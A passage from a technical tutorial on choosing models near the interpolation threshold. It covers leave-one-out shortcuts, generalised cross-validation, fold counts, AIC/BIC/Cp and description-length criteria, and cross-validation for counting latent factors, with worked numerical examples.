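leave-one-out error of sample i = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

To see why, fit the model without sample i and call its prediction for that sample ỹᵢ. Now put the sample back, but with ỹᵢ as its outcome. The existing coefficients predict this outcome exactly, so the extra sample adds nothing to the squared error and the best fit stays the same. The fitted value for sample i in the altered data is therefore ỹᵢ. The altered data differ from the real data only in one outcome, which moved by ỹᵢ − yᵢ, so the fitted value moved by hᵢᵢ times that:

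ỹᵢ = ŷᵢ + hᵢᵢ(ỹᵢ − yᵢ)

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and rearranging gives the formula. The argument also works for ridge regression with a fixed λ, since the penalty doesn't depend on the outcomes.

Fitting one coefficient with no intercept to two samples, with inputs 1 and 2 and outcomes 6 and 7, gives a least-squares coefficient of 4 and residuals of 2 and −1. The leverages are 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing each residual by one minus its leverage gives leave-one-out errors of 2/0.8 = 2.5 and −1/0.2 = −5. Refitting confirms these errors: without the first sample, the coefficient is 3.5 and the prediction for that sample is 3.5, and without the second, the coefficient is 6 and the prediction is 12. The second sample has the smaller residual but the larger leave-one-out error because it pulled the original line towards itself.

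When samples are clustered, an analyst has to leave out a whole cluster at a time. By the same argument, the held-out errors are (I − H)⁻¹e, where e is the vector of residuals in the cluster and H is the cluster's block of the matrix that turns outcomes into fitted values. With 30 clusters of ten, leaving one out raises the ratio of parameters to samples by a factor of only 30/29.

Logistic regression has no exact shortcut, but there is a good approximation. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error...*, give a formula that takes a single step from the full fit towards the fit without sample i. In logistic regression it replaces each fitted score (the weighted sum before it becomes a probability) by

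score + h/(1 − h) × (probability − label) / (probability × (1 − probability))

Here h is a leverage that weights each sample by its probability × (1 − probability). The step moves each sample's score away from its label, which undoes that sample's effect on the fit. On the hospital records with 170 patients, where the bootstrap overstated the AUC by 0.076, Park and Lee found that approximate leave-one-out understated it by 0.006 on average.

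### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces every leverage by the average leverage. The leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom, df, so

GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)²

For least squares, df = p, and the expected training error in the running example is 1 − p/n. Dividing this by (1 − p/n)² gives 1/(1 − p/n), which is 2.0 at 50 features, 5.0 at 80 and 10 at 90, compared with true errors of 2.02, 5.21 and 11.0. At 80 features, the formula can estimate a prediction error of about 5 from a training error of 0.2 because the divisor accounts for the noise that the 80 coefficients absorb.

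GCV averages the leverages, which can hide a sample that dominates the fit. In the two-sample example, the mean squared leave-one-out error is 15.6, but GCV gives 2.5/0.25 = 10. GCV also doesn't account for clusters, because it treats every row as an independent sample.

At p = n both formulas break down. Every residual is zero and every leverage is 1, so they give zero divided by zero, and the same holds for any larger model that fits the data exactly. The leave-one-out errors still exist, because the analyst could refit without each sample. A ridge penalty makes them computable again. Let G = XXᵀ + λI, where X is the table of inputs with one row per sample and I is the identity matrix. The residuals are then λG⁻¹y and the quantities 1 − hᵢᵢ are λ times the diagonal of G⁻¹. The λ cancels, which leaves

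leave-one-out error of sample i = (G⁻¹y)ᵢ / (G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Setting λ to zero in this expression gives the leave-one-out errors of the minimum-norm solution, as long as XXᵀ has an inverse. For two samples with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and outcomes 6 and 7, the exact fit has coefficients 6 and 1 and no training error, but the formula gives leave-one-out errors of 2.5 and 1. Refitting without each sample in turn gives the same errors. For example, without the first sample, the minimum-norm solution is (3.5, 3.5), which predicts 3.5 instead of 6.

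GCV has a similar limit. With 150 features, 100 samples and |β|² = 4, its large-sample value is 4.33, close to the true 4.37. The tuned ridge fit with 95 features has about 60 degrees of freedom, so GCV divides its training error of about 0.40 by 0.16, which gives about 2.5.

### How far to trust these estimates

According to Park and Lee's summary of earlier work, Patil and others proved in 2021 that leave-one-out and GCV converge to the actual squared error of least-squares and ridge fits when p grows in proportion to n. In the same year, Xu and others proved consistency for linear regression in that regime. Both results concern the error of the particular model the analyst has fitted, which is usually what she wants to know.

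Rahnama Rad and colleagues proved a bound for finite samples that also covers penalised logistic regression. The mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n, even when p exceeds n. For ridge, the constant grows as the penalty shrinks, and without a penalty the bound can become useless.

These theorems assume that features behave like random draws of a convenient kind, which a network's activations might not. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on image-recognition networks. They described each image by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, which gives far more features than images. They fitted ridge regressions at many sample sizes and penalties and compared GCV with the error on new images. Across five combinations of network and dataset, the correlation was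 between 0.979 and 0.999, and more than 90% of the predictions had both absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. A measure based on the length of the coefficient vector, which many theoretical bounds use, correlated negatively with the true error in all five.

GCV was least accurate at weak penalties, and the error bound that Wei and colleagues prove also grows as 1/λ, so analysts should be careful with GCV when the penalty is weak. The experiment is good evidence about GCV's accuracy for ridge probes with squared error. It is weaker evidence for logistic probes on language models, which have a different loss and a different kind of activation.

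### How many folds

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, argue against the common textbook warning that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets overlap almost completely, which they consider mostly wrong. They divide the variance of a cross-validation estimate into one part due to the random draw of the data and another due to the random assignment of samples to folds. For a measure such as squared error, K-fold cross-validation tests every sample once and trains on every sample equally often, whatever K is. Under their conditions, the leading 1/n term of the variance is therefore the same for every K.

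Leave-one-out also has no variance from how samples are assigned to folds, because there is only one way to leave out each sample in turn. Under further conditions it has the smallest variance of any K, and an analyst limited to a fixed number of fits should use them for more folds instead of repeating the split. In one simulation of a smoothing method with 250 samples, the variance of the estimated squared error fell steadily from 2 folds to 5, to 10 and to leave-one-out.

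Do these conditions hold near the threshold? One of them is that the variance approaches the same limit for every training size under comparison. If p grows in proportion to n, it generally won't, since 5-fold and leave-one-out then train at different ratios. The running example makes this concrete, because the variance of a single held-out squared error has an exact formula there. With 10 features it is 2.64 for 5-fold, 2.55 for 10-fold and 2.49 for leave-one-out, so K makes almost no difference. With 80 features it is 271 for 10-fold and 68 for leave-one-out, and for 5-fold it isn't finite. (The variance of the average also depends on how the held-out errors are correlated, which these figures leave out.)

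Another condition is that samples affect the estimate mostly one at a time. If only two samples vary much along some direction, dropping either one is harmless because the other still determines the coefficient, but dropping both leaves the coefficient almost undetermined. Near the threshold, many directions depend on only a few samples, so joint effects are probably large.

The claim that leave-one-out has the smallest variance also depends on the variance not rising with training size. Just past the threshold it probably does rise, since more samples bring the fit closer to the peak. An analyst with 110 features might well get a steadier estimate from 5-fold cross-validation, but that estimate would be around 4.85 when the true error is 12.47.

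Below the threshold, leave-one-out is the better choice for an unpenalised fit, mainly because it has much less bias. Close to the threshold on either side, an unpenalised fit is not worth using whatever the number of folds, K, so the analyst should add a penalty before choosing K.

The AUC is an exception to the advice to use many folds. It compares positive cases with negative ones, but ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer pairs, and leave-one-out has none. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, 5-fold estimates of the AUC varied less than 10-fold ones at every sample size. They recommend dividing positives and negatives into K folds separately and holding out each combination of one positive and one negative fold in turn, which takes K² fits. For a probe, it is easier to choose the penalty by leave-one-out log loss (the average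 negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) and compute the AUC only on data not used in that choice.

All of this assumes that each sample is a row that can be left out whole. To choose the number of latent factors in a table of scores, the analyst has to hold out individual entries instead, which a later section covers.

### The one-standard-error rule

Cross-validation errors are noisy, so a candidate often has the lowest error by luck. The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest candidate whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error is usually the standard deviation of the K fold errors divided by √K. Suppose that models with 10, 20 and 40 features have cross-validation errors of 1.34, 1.26 and 1.22, and that the standard error of the last is 0.08. The cutoff is then 1.30, so the analyst chooses the model with 20 features.

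The tolerance can be large. In the running example, with 100 samples and 10 features, the standard error is about 0.16, which is more than the 0.11 that estimating all 10 coefficients adds to the error. An analyst who only wants accurate predictions may do better with the minimum. The rule makes more sense when she has another reason to prefer a simpler model, such as wanting to interpret it.

The standard error can also be wrong because it treats each fitted model as fixed and leaves out the effect of refitting. O'Connell and Speiser show that this effect disappears from the leading term when a model is scored by the same smooth loss it minimises, as with logistic regression and log loss. In their simulation with the Brier score, which the smoother didn't minimise, the effect made up 45% of the leading term.

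Near the threshold, the one-standard-error rule can select a worse model, because a smaller model isn't always safer. Suppose the candidates are minimum-norm fits with 120, 150 and 200 features, and |β|² = 4. Their expected 5-fold errors are 4.38, 4.03 and 4.07, with a standard error of roughly 0.6. The rule selects 120 features because that is the smallest model within one standard error of the best. Its true error is 6.9, compared with 4.4 for 150 features. It is better to apply the rule to the penalty strength, because a stronger penalty always lowers the effective degrees of freedom and so moves the fit away from the peak.

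The rule also doesn't correct the optimistic bias that comes from picking the best of many candidates. Correcting it requires nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection process inside each fold. The section on reporting covers this method.

### What to use at each ratio

The following recommendations are for squared error, with n as the number of independent samples or clusters.

| Ratio p/n | Recommendation |
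|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 5 or 10 folds are enough, with or without a penalty. |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Use the leave-one-out formula, or at least 10 folds. |
| 0.5 to 2 | Add a ridge penalty and choose its strength by leave-one-out or GCV. If the method needs refitting, use at least 10 folds. |
| Above 2 | Choose the penalty by leave-one-out, GCV or 10 folds. Include very weak penalties among the candidates. |

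For logistic regression, the dangerous range starts at about half these ratios or lower, because the classes become separable at or below p/n = 0.5. In Park and Lee's hospital data, 18 of 200 unpenalised fits failed at p/n = 0.2, so a logistic probe should have a penalty when p/n is about 0.1 or higher. Analysts reporting an AUC should also avoid bootstrap corrections unless p/n is only a few hundredths.

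## Selection criteria computed from a single fit

A selection criterion adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the training error of a single fit, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest total. Unlike cross-validation, this requires no held-out samples. The usual penalties work well when a model has few parameters for its sample size, but near the interpolation threshold, the two most common criteria can rank a model full of irrelevant features above one with no features.

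### What each criterion estimates

Mallows' Cp estimates the fixed-X error of a least-squares fit, which is the error on fresh outcomes at the training inputs. With k for the number of fitted parameters and σ̂² for an estimate of the noise variance, it is

Cp = training error + 2σ̂² × k/n

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) applies to any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. It estimates how well the fitted model would predict fresh outcomes, scored by −2 times the logarithm of the probability it gives them. For regression with Gaussian noise of unknown variance, leaving out constants that all candidates share,

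AIC = n ln(training error) + 2k

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the coefficient values that seemed plausible beforehand. A model with many coefficients spreads its bets over many possible datasets, so it gives a lower probability to any one of them. With n samples, the data determine each coefficient to within about 1/√n, so each one costs a factor of about 1/√n in probability. On the scale of AIC this is a penalty of ln n per parameter:

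BIC = n ln(training error) + k ln n

Arlot and Celisse class Cp and AIC as criteria for prediction and BIC as one for identifying the true model. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2022) notes that BIC finds the true model as n grows to infinity if the number of candidate features stays fixed. AIC and BIC both rely on approximations that require k to be small compared with n. AICc corrects AIC for small samples.

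### How AIC and BIC fail on pure noise

Suppose there are 100 samples, the outcome is noise with variance 1, and none of the features is related to it. The correct model is then the empty one. With k noise features, the expected training error is 1 − k/100. Substituting this into the formulas gives the following scores relative to the empty model. A negative score means the criterion ranks the model with noise features above the empty one.

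| Noise features k | Training error | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | +9 | +36 | +12 |
| 50 | 0.50 | +31 | +161 | +135 |
| 80 | 0.20 | −1 | +207 | +681 |
| 90 | 0.10 | −50 | +184 | +1,770 |
| 95 | 0.05 | −110 | +138 | +4,450 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −263 | −5 | undefined |

AIC scores a model with 95 noise features far better than a model with none, even though the noise features raise the expected prediction error from 1 to 24.75. BIC doesn't rank the noise features above none until there are 99 of them.

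This happens because both criteria use the logarithm of the training error, so they depend on the percentage by which a feature cuts that error. AIC accepts a feature if the cut is more than about 2%, and BIC if it is more than about 4.5%. The first noise feature cuts the training error by 1% on average, so both criteria reject it. The 96th cuts it by 20%, from 0.05 to 0.04, so both accept it.

These figures use the mean training error, but the training error varies from dataset to dataset. The true average of AIC is even lower, because the logarithm drops sharply when the training error is unusually small. With 95 features, AIC averages about −130, with a standard deviation of about 69. BIC is also less reliable than the table suggests, since it favours 95 noise features over none in about 6% of datasets, and 98 noise features over none in about 42%.

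BIC fails because its derivation drops terms that matter near the threshold. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* lists these terms, including −(k + 2) ln(training error), which is negligible when n is large and k is fixed. This term grows as the training error shrinks, because the data seem to determine the coefficients more precisely when the estimated noise is small. With 99 noise features it is 465, more than BIC's whole penalty of 456. Restoring it alone would change the score from −5 to about +460.

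The ratio at which AIC fails is about the same for any sample size. Adding k noise features changes the AIC score by n(ln(1 − k/n) + 2k/n), which turns negative at k/n ≈ 0.80. The same expression, with k/n replaced by c, the number of outcomes divided by n, appears in regressions that predict many outcomes from the same features, where each added feature brings one coefficient per outcome. *Strong consistency of the AIC, BIC, Cp and KOO methods...* (2018) proves that AIC almost surely misses the true model under a condition that, for a small true model, reduces to ln(1 − c) + 2c < 0. When c is below that limit, AIC can do better than BIC. *Consistent Bayesian Information Criterion Based on a Mixture Prior...* (2022) describes a 2015 result that, with many outcomes, AIC finds the true model in the long run and BIC doesn't.

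### The correction in AICc

AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is an approximation, but Gaussian regression allows an exact calculation. Take a model with p features that misses no signal, and let σ̂² be its training error, which also serves as its estimate of the noise variance. Its score on any n outcomes is

n ln σ̂² + (sum of squared errors)/σ̂²

On the training outcomes, the second term is exactly n. On fresh outcomes at the same inputs, it averages n(n + p)/(n − p − 2). The difference between the two is the penalty that AIC should charge:

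2n(p + 1)/(n − p − 2) = 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k is p + 1, because the noise variance is a fitted parameter too. The first part is AIC's penalty and the second is the correction that AICc adds. If the analyst counts only the features, as in the table, the denominator is n − p − 1, the same as in the formula for prediction error. Both denominators come from averaging the reciprocal of a squared length that shrinks as p approaches n. For AICc it is the length of the residuals, and for prediction error it is the length of the part of a feature that the other features can't reproduce.

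With 90 noise features, the correction is 2 × 90 × 91/9 = 1,820, which raises the score from AIC's −50 to +1,770. At k = n − 1 the correction's denominator is zero. For larger k the correction is negative, so software that still applies it rewards extra parameters.

AICc can be too strict for an analyst who only wants accurate predictions. If 60 features carry a signal of variance 4, the model that uses them has an expected prediction error of 2.54, compared with 5 for the empty model, yet its AICc is about 55 points worse. Its training error of 0.4 underestimates the true noise variance of 1, and AICc penalises this underestimate as well as the prediction error.

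### Why Cp needs a noise estimate

Cp avoids the logarithm but requires a value for the noise variance. Analysts usually estimate it from the largest candidate model, dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p. With 95 features and 100 samples, this estimate has only five residual degrees of freedom, and its standard deviation is 63% of the true variance. At p = n, the estimate is undefined because both the sum of squared residuals and n − p are zero.

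If the estimate of the noise variance happens to be low, the Cp penalty is also low. When the full model has 95 features and all are noise, Cp ranks it above the empty model in about 22% of datasets. With 50 noise features, this happens in less than 1%. It is safer to estimate the variance from repeated measurements of the same case, or from a smaller model that the analyst trusts to contain the signal.

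Even with the exact noise variance, Cp is unreliable near the threshold because it estimates fixed-X error. *Consistent Risk Estimation in Moderately High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Xu, Maleki and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection to both Cp and AIC. If 95 features carry a signal of variance 4, Cp with the correct noise variance averages 1.95 for the full model and 5 for the empty one. Minimizing Cp therefore selects the full model, whose error on new inputs is 24.75.

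### Description length

Another way to penalise complexity is to count bits. An efficient code uses log₂(1/q) bits for an outcome of probability q, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that predicts the data well therefore also compresses it well. But the receiver of the message needs the model in order to decode it, so the sender has to pay for both:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

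The minimum description length principle selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. In the simplest version, the sender states each coefficient to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, or 3.3 bits for 100 samples. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, note that this version is equivalent to BIC, so it also fails when parameters are nearly as many as samples. With 99 noise features, the coefficients take 329 bits and appear to shorten the description of the data by 332. The reduction isn't real, because a training error of 0.01 requires coefficients stated more precisely than 1/√n, and the code doesn't count the extra digits.

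A more refined code, normalised maximum likelihood, doesn't encode the coefficients. Its penalty for a model depends on how well the model could have fitted every possible dataset. Past the threshold, a linear model can fit every dataset exactly, so the penalty is infinite and the code doesn't exist.

Dwivedi and colleagues get around this by building the code from ridge regression. In practice, the analyst chooses the penalty strength λ that minimises

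(sum of squared errors + λ|β̂|²)/(2σ²) + ½ Σ ln(1 + s²/λ)

where β̂ is the ridge fit and the sum runs over the directions in which the features vary, each with its squared variation s². The last term grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the criterion never selects an unpenalised fit. For the single sample with an input of 1 and an outcome of 6, and noise of variance 1, the best λ is 1/35, which gives a coefficient of 5.83. With noise of variance 9, the best λ is 1/3 and the coefficient is 4.5. As with Cp, the answer depends on a noise variance that is hard to estimate near the threshold.

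The supporting theorem concerns fixed-X error, so the evidence about new inputs comes from experiments. In simulations with 100 samples and between 10 and 1,000 features, choosing ridge fits by the criterion gave test errors very close to those from leave-one-out. On 19 tabular datasets, the criterion tended to beat cross-validation when samples were scarce, and the advantage shrank as samples were added. In a third test, models predicted the activity of 50 small brain regions from 1,280 features of film clips, with 7,200 time points for training. Cross-validation was slightly better for most regions, but the criterion was much better for some of the others. Dwivedi and colleagues also say that the criterion takes less computation than K-fold cross-validation, but so does the leave-one-out formula for ridge regression.

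### Comparing models that fit exactly

Past the threshold every unpenalised model has zero training error, so AIC and BIC are minus infinity for all of them. BIC's derivation also breaks down. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, explain that it approximates the likelihood by a single peak, whereas here a whole flat region of coefficient vectors fits equally well. They return to the marginal likelihood and work it out for models that fit exactly. For the minimum-norm solution β̂ of a linear regression, the result is

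IIC = ln|β̂|² + (1/n) Σ ln s² − ln n

The formula measures how improbable the training outcomes would be if there were no noise and the true coefficients came from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the variance that best fits the data, so lower values are better. As features are added, the first term usually falls because the minimum-norm solution gets shorter, while the second rises because features with more total variation could have produced a wider range of outcomes.

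In the running example, with 100 samples and a signal of variance 4, using average values for both terms gives a criterion of 2.55 for 105 features, 2.01 for 110, 1.50 for 150, 1.48 for 200, 1.54 for 400 and 1.58 for 1,000. Although the criterion ignores noise, it ranks these sizes almost as the true error does. Both are lowest at 200 features, and the rankings differ only in the order of 150 and 400.

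Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, tested the criterion on seven image datasets and one of facial temperatures, using random wave-shaped features. Its rank correlation with test error was 1.00 on six datasets, 0.98 on another and 0.80 on the temperatures. These correlations may overstate the criterion's usefulness, because with such features the error often keeps falling as the model grows past the threshold, so ranking models by size alone might do about as well. The more informative test used polynomial features of the temperature data, which predicted poorly. In that test the criterion no longer fell steadily with model size, and it roughly followed the test error. Hu and Hodgkinson call their support for the underlying tradeoff "far from conclusive".

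*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same techniques to derive an upper bound on prediction error, but the model with the smaller bound doesn't necessarily have the smaller error.

For most analysts, the main limitation is that the criterion compares only models that fit exactly. It can't be used to find a much smaller model that predicts better, as the first 10 features alone do in the running example. It also doesn't cover the usual loss for logistic probes. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using the Brier score for classification instead.

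### When to prefer a criterion to cross-validation

A selection criterion such as AIC is a reasonable choice when the ratio of features to samples, p/n, is below about 0.1. Dividing AIC by n and exponentiating gives an estimate of prediction error. With 100 samples and 10 features, the estimate is 1.10, close to the true error of 1.11, but with 50 features it is 1.36 and the true error is 2.02. For least squares and ridge regression, the leave-one-out formula takes as little computation and remains accurate at higher ratios, so criteria save computing time mainly for models that have no such formula.

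Arlot and Celisse report that Cp is often more accurate than cross-validation in least-squares regression, provided that the noise has the same variance for every sample and the number of candidate models doesn't grow too fast with n. Cp can overfit badly when the noise variance differs between samples, so they recommend cross-validation whenever equal variance is in doubt. They add that when the signal is weak, a somewhat heavier penalty than that of AIC or Cp often leads to better predictions.

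The condition on the number of candidates rules out searching through many features for the best ones. With 100 samples, the best of 1,000 noise features typically lowers n ln(training error) by about 12, while AIC adds a penalty of 2 for that feature and BIC adds 4.6.

The criteria also assume independent samples. Suppose a new feature cuts the training error by 5% on the 300 sentences derived from 30 originals. This lowers n ln(training error) by 15.4 with n = 300 but by 1.5 with n = 30, which is less than AIC's penalty of 2 for an extra parameter. Cross-validation accounts for the dependence without a correction to n if it holds out all sentences from the same original together.

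BIC has an advantage over leave-one-out cross-validation for finding the true model, because leave-one-out tends to keep some irrelevant features no matter how many samples there are. To use BIC for this purpose, the analyst needs a short list of candidates that plausibly includes the true model, and far more independent samples than parameters.

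## Choosing the number of latent factors

The criteria in the previous section penalize each parameter, but counting parameters works badly for latent factors. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (Owen and Perry, 2009) cites tests of this kind that wrongly found a factor 66% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The fitting procedure searches all possible directions for the one that fits best, so even in pure noise the first factor fits much better than expected from its parameter count. Analysts therefore use cross-validation or compare their table with random ones. Both methods work, except for the most obvious form of cross-validation.

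### Components and factors

In this section, n is the number of rows in a table (such as models) and p is the number of columns (such as benchmarks). Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's average, then finds the direction along which the rows vary most, called the first component. A direction is a set of p column weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The variance of the rows along a component is its eigenvalue.

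Keeping the first k components gives the rank-k table closest to the data in squared error. For n models and p benchmarks, such a table has k(n + p − k) free parameters. With 50 models and 20 benchmarks, the data have 1,000 entries, and the approximation has 201 free parameters at rank 3, 600 at rank 10, and 1,000 at rank 20, where the fit is exact.

Factor analysis models each entry as a sum of factor scores times loadings, plus noise, with a separate noise variance for each column. Probabilistic PCA is the special case in which all columns have the same noise variance. Castiglione, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent estimation of generalized matrix factorization models*, point out that PCA is the maximum-likelihood fit under a Gaussian model, so it may be a poor choice for counts or yes-or-no outcomes.

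### Why holding out rows fails

The obvious way to choose k is to fit the components on some rows and measure how well they reconstruct the others. Suppose four people take three tests, and each score is written as a difference from the test's average:

| Person | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| C | −7 | −11 | −6 |
| D | −9 | −5 | −10 |

People who do well on one test do well on all of them, so one factor explains most of the variance in the table. The three components point along (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), with eigenvalues of 192, 8 and 6.

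A fifth person, held out of the fit, has scores of 10, 6 and 2. With one component, the closest reconstruction is (6, 6, 6), and the squared error is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. With two, it is (8, 4, 6), with an error of 24. With three, it is (10, 6, 2), with no error. The analyst would keep all three components whatever the fifth person's scores were, because three directions at right angles can reproduce any three numbers.

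The reconstruction uses the same scores it is supposed to predict. Finding the closest point is a least-squares regression of the row's p entries on the k components, so its error is a training error with k parameters and p samples. In pure noise of variance 1, this error averages 1 − k/p per entry, just as the training error of an ordinary regression with p parameters and n samples averages 1 − p/n. Leaving the row out when finding the components doesn't fix this, because the second step still fits the row's own scores.

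This breaks a requirement that Bro, Kjeldahl, Smilde and colleagues (2008) state in *Cross-validation of component models*: a prediction must be independent of what it predicts. They judged that most implementations of cross-validation for PCA at the time didn't meet it.

### Holding out single entries

One repair is to hide each entry of the held-out row in turn:

1. Leave out a group of rows, and compute the column averages and the components from the others.
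2. For each held-out row, hide one entry and find the k scores that best fit the remaining p − 1 entries.
3. Use those scores to predict the hidden entry and record the squared error.
4. Repeat for every entry and every group of rows, and choose the k with the lowest total.

In the example, a one-component model predicts each score as the average of the person's other two. The predictions are 4, 6 and 8, and the squared errors add up to 36 + 0 + 36 = 72. A two-component model assumes that the third score is the average of the first two. From scores of 6 and 2 on the last two tests it predicts −2 on the first, and the total error is much larger:

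| Components | Error when projecting the whole row | Error when predicting hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 1 | 32 | 72 |
| 2 | 24 | 324 |
| 3 | 0 | no unique prediction |

Hiding entries picks one component. This takes no extra fitting, because the leave-one-out formula for least squares applies here too: divide the projection's error on an entry by 1 minus the entry's leverage. The leverage is the sum of the squared weights of the entry's column in the k components, which is 1/3 for each test when k = 1. The projection misses the first score by 4, so the prediction from the other two tests misses it by 4/(1 − 1/3) = 6. In pure noise, the expected error per entry is at least 1/(1 − k/p), so it rises with every added component.

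Another version hides entries scattered over the whole table. Owen and Perry describe Svante Wold's 1978 procedure, which divides the entries into four to seven groups, each running along diagonals of the table. The analyst hides one group and fits the model to the remaining entries by alternating between two regressions, one estimating the loadings with the scores fixed and the other estimating the scores with the loadings fixed. This also works for a table that already has missing entries. The alternating fit can stop short of the best solution, so the analyst should run it from several starting points.

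It is hard to hide an entry from every step. A well-known method by Eastment and Krzanowski takes the loadings from a fit without the entry's row and the scores from a fit without its column, but it takes each component's sign from a fit to the full table, which includes the entry. According to Owen and Perry, the method's error usually keeps falling as components are added, so analysts have to make awkward corrections. In their simulations with 50 rows, 40 columns and 10 equally strong factors, the method consistently picked a rank near 20, the largest they tried.

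### Holding out a block of rows and columns

Ruben Gabriel proposed a cleaner way to hide an entry in 2002, and Owen and Perry extended it to blocks. The analyst chooses some rows and some columns to hold out, which divides the table into four parts:

| | Held-out columns | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rows | A | B |
| Other rows | C | D |

She fits k components to D alone and then predicts A as

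Â = B D̂ₖ⁺ C

where D̂ₖ is the rank-k fit and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of division for tables. In other words, she uses the other rows to learn how the held-out columns depend on the k main components of the other columns, and applies that rule to the held-out rows. None of the entries in A enter the calculation.

The three systems in Section 1 scored 20 and 40, 30 and 60, and 35 and 70 on two tests. To predict the first system's score of 20, we set B = 40, C = (30, 35) and D = (60, 70). The formula gives 40 × (60 × 30 + 70 × 35)/(60² + 70²) = 20. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact whenever the whole table and D both have rank k.

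The size of the block matters. In pure noise of variance 1, holding out r rows and s columns, a one-factor model has an expected error per entry of about

1 + 1/(√(n − r) + √(p − s))²

while a model without factors has an error of 1. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the unnecessary factor adds 0.00025 when the analyst holds out single entries, 0.0005 when she holds out half the rows and half the columns, and 0.00125 when she holds out 80% of each. Larger blocks therefore make it easier to reject useless factors. They also leave less data in D, which makes it easier to miss real ones.

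Owen and Perry recommend dividing both rows and columns into two or three groups, which takes four or nine fits. In their simulations with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, holding out blocks of 500 by 500 led to the lowest achievable error in all 60 datasets. In a smaller simulation with 50 rows and 40 columns, holding out blocks of 25 rows by 20 columns did poorly when there were 10 equal factors, because the retained block, D, was then small for that many factors. Holding out single entries or square blocks of up to 10 by 10 did better. In the smaller simulation, two of three BIC-style criteria always chose the largest rank, and the third chose a single factor when there were 10.

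On real data the error curve can be nearly flat. For 133 gene-expression measurements of 44,928 probes each, the error was lowest at rank 41 but almost as low at many other ranks. In a school test with 3,778 students and 260 questions, block validation chose 14 factors, although one factor alone accounted for about 60% of the mean square. Part of that 60% reflects the average rate of correct answers, because the answers were marked 0 or 1 and the table was not centred.

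Block validation can miss a factor that affects only a few rows or columns, because holding those out leaves no evidence of the factor in the remaining data. Owen and Perry warn that the method may choose too few factors for a table with many small clusters of near-duplicate rows. This is a problem only if the analyst wants to find those factors. She usually doesn't want a separate factor for each set of paraphrases, for example, so she should hold out each set together, as in ordinary cross-validation.

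### Scoring held-out rows by likelihood

An analyst can also hold out whole rows safely if she doesn't reconstruct them. A model with a noise term gives every possible row a probability density, and she can ask how probable the held-out rows were. Under a Gaussian model with covariance matrix Σ, a centred row x gets the score

ln|Σ| + xᵀΣ⁻¹x

plus a constant, where lower is better. For k factors, Σ = LLᵀ + Ψ, where L is the table of loadings and Ψ holds the noise variances.

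The row enters this formula only as the outcome, since there are no scores to fit to it. The first term penalizes a model that allows for a lot of variation, and the second penalizes one that allows for too little.

In the example with three tests, probabilistic PCA with one component has a noise variance of 7, the average of the two remaining eigenvalues. The fifth person's squared distance is 108 along the first component and 32 in the other directions, so the score is ln 192 + 2 ln 7 + 108/192 + 32/7 = 14.28. This is again the best score. With no components the score is 14.73. With two it is 14.69, because the noise variance falls to 6, which makes the remaining squared distance of 24 improbable.

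This approach depends on the noise model. scikit-learn's *Model selection with Probabilistic PCA and Factor Analysis (FA)*, a demonstration from a widely used Python library, uses 500 rows, 25 columns and five true factors. It compares ranks of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 by the likelihood of held-out rows:

| Method | Equal noise in all columns | Unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, held-out likelihood | 5 | 20 |
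| PCA, Minka's automatic choice | 5 | 18 |
| Factor analysis, held-out likelihood | 5 | 5 |

Minka's method approximates the marginal likelihood, as BIC does, and can choose any rank. In the unequal case, the standard deviation of the noise varied between 0.5 and 1.5 across columns, so the noisiest column had up to nine times the noise variance of the quietest. PCA uses a single noise variance for all columns, so it can describe a noisy column correctly only by giving that column its own component. Doing so improves the fit to held-out rows, because the extra variance is present there too. Factor analysis puts that variance in Ψ instead.

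This result comes from one simulated dataset and a coarse grid of ranks, but the same problem can arise wherever columns have unequal noise. The dataset had 20 rows per column, which was plenty, and adding more would only strengthen the apparent evidence for PCA's extra components. Benchmarks with different numbers of questions also have unequal noise, so factor analysis is the better choice for counting factors when there are enough rows to estimate a separate noise variance for each column.

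### Similarity matrices

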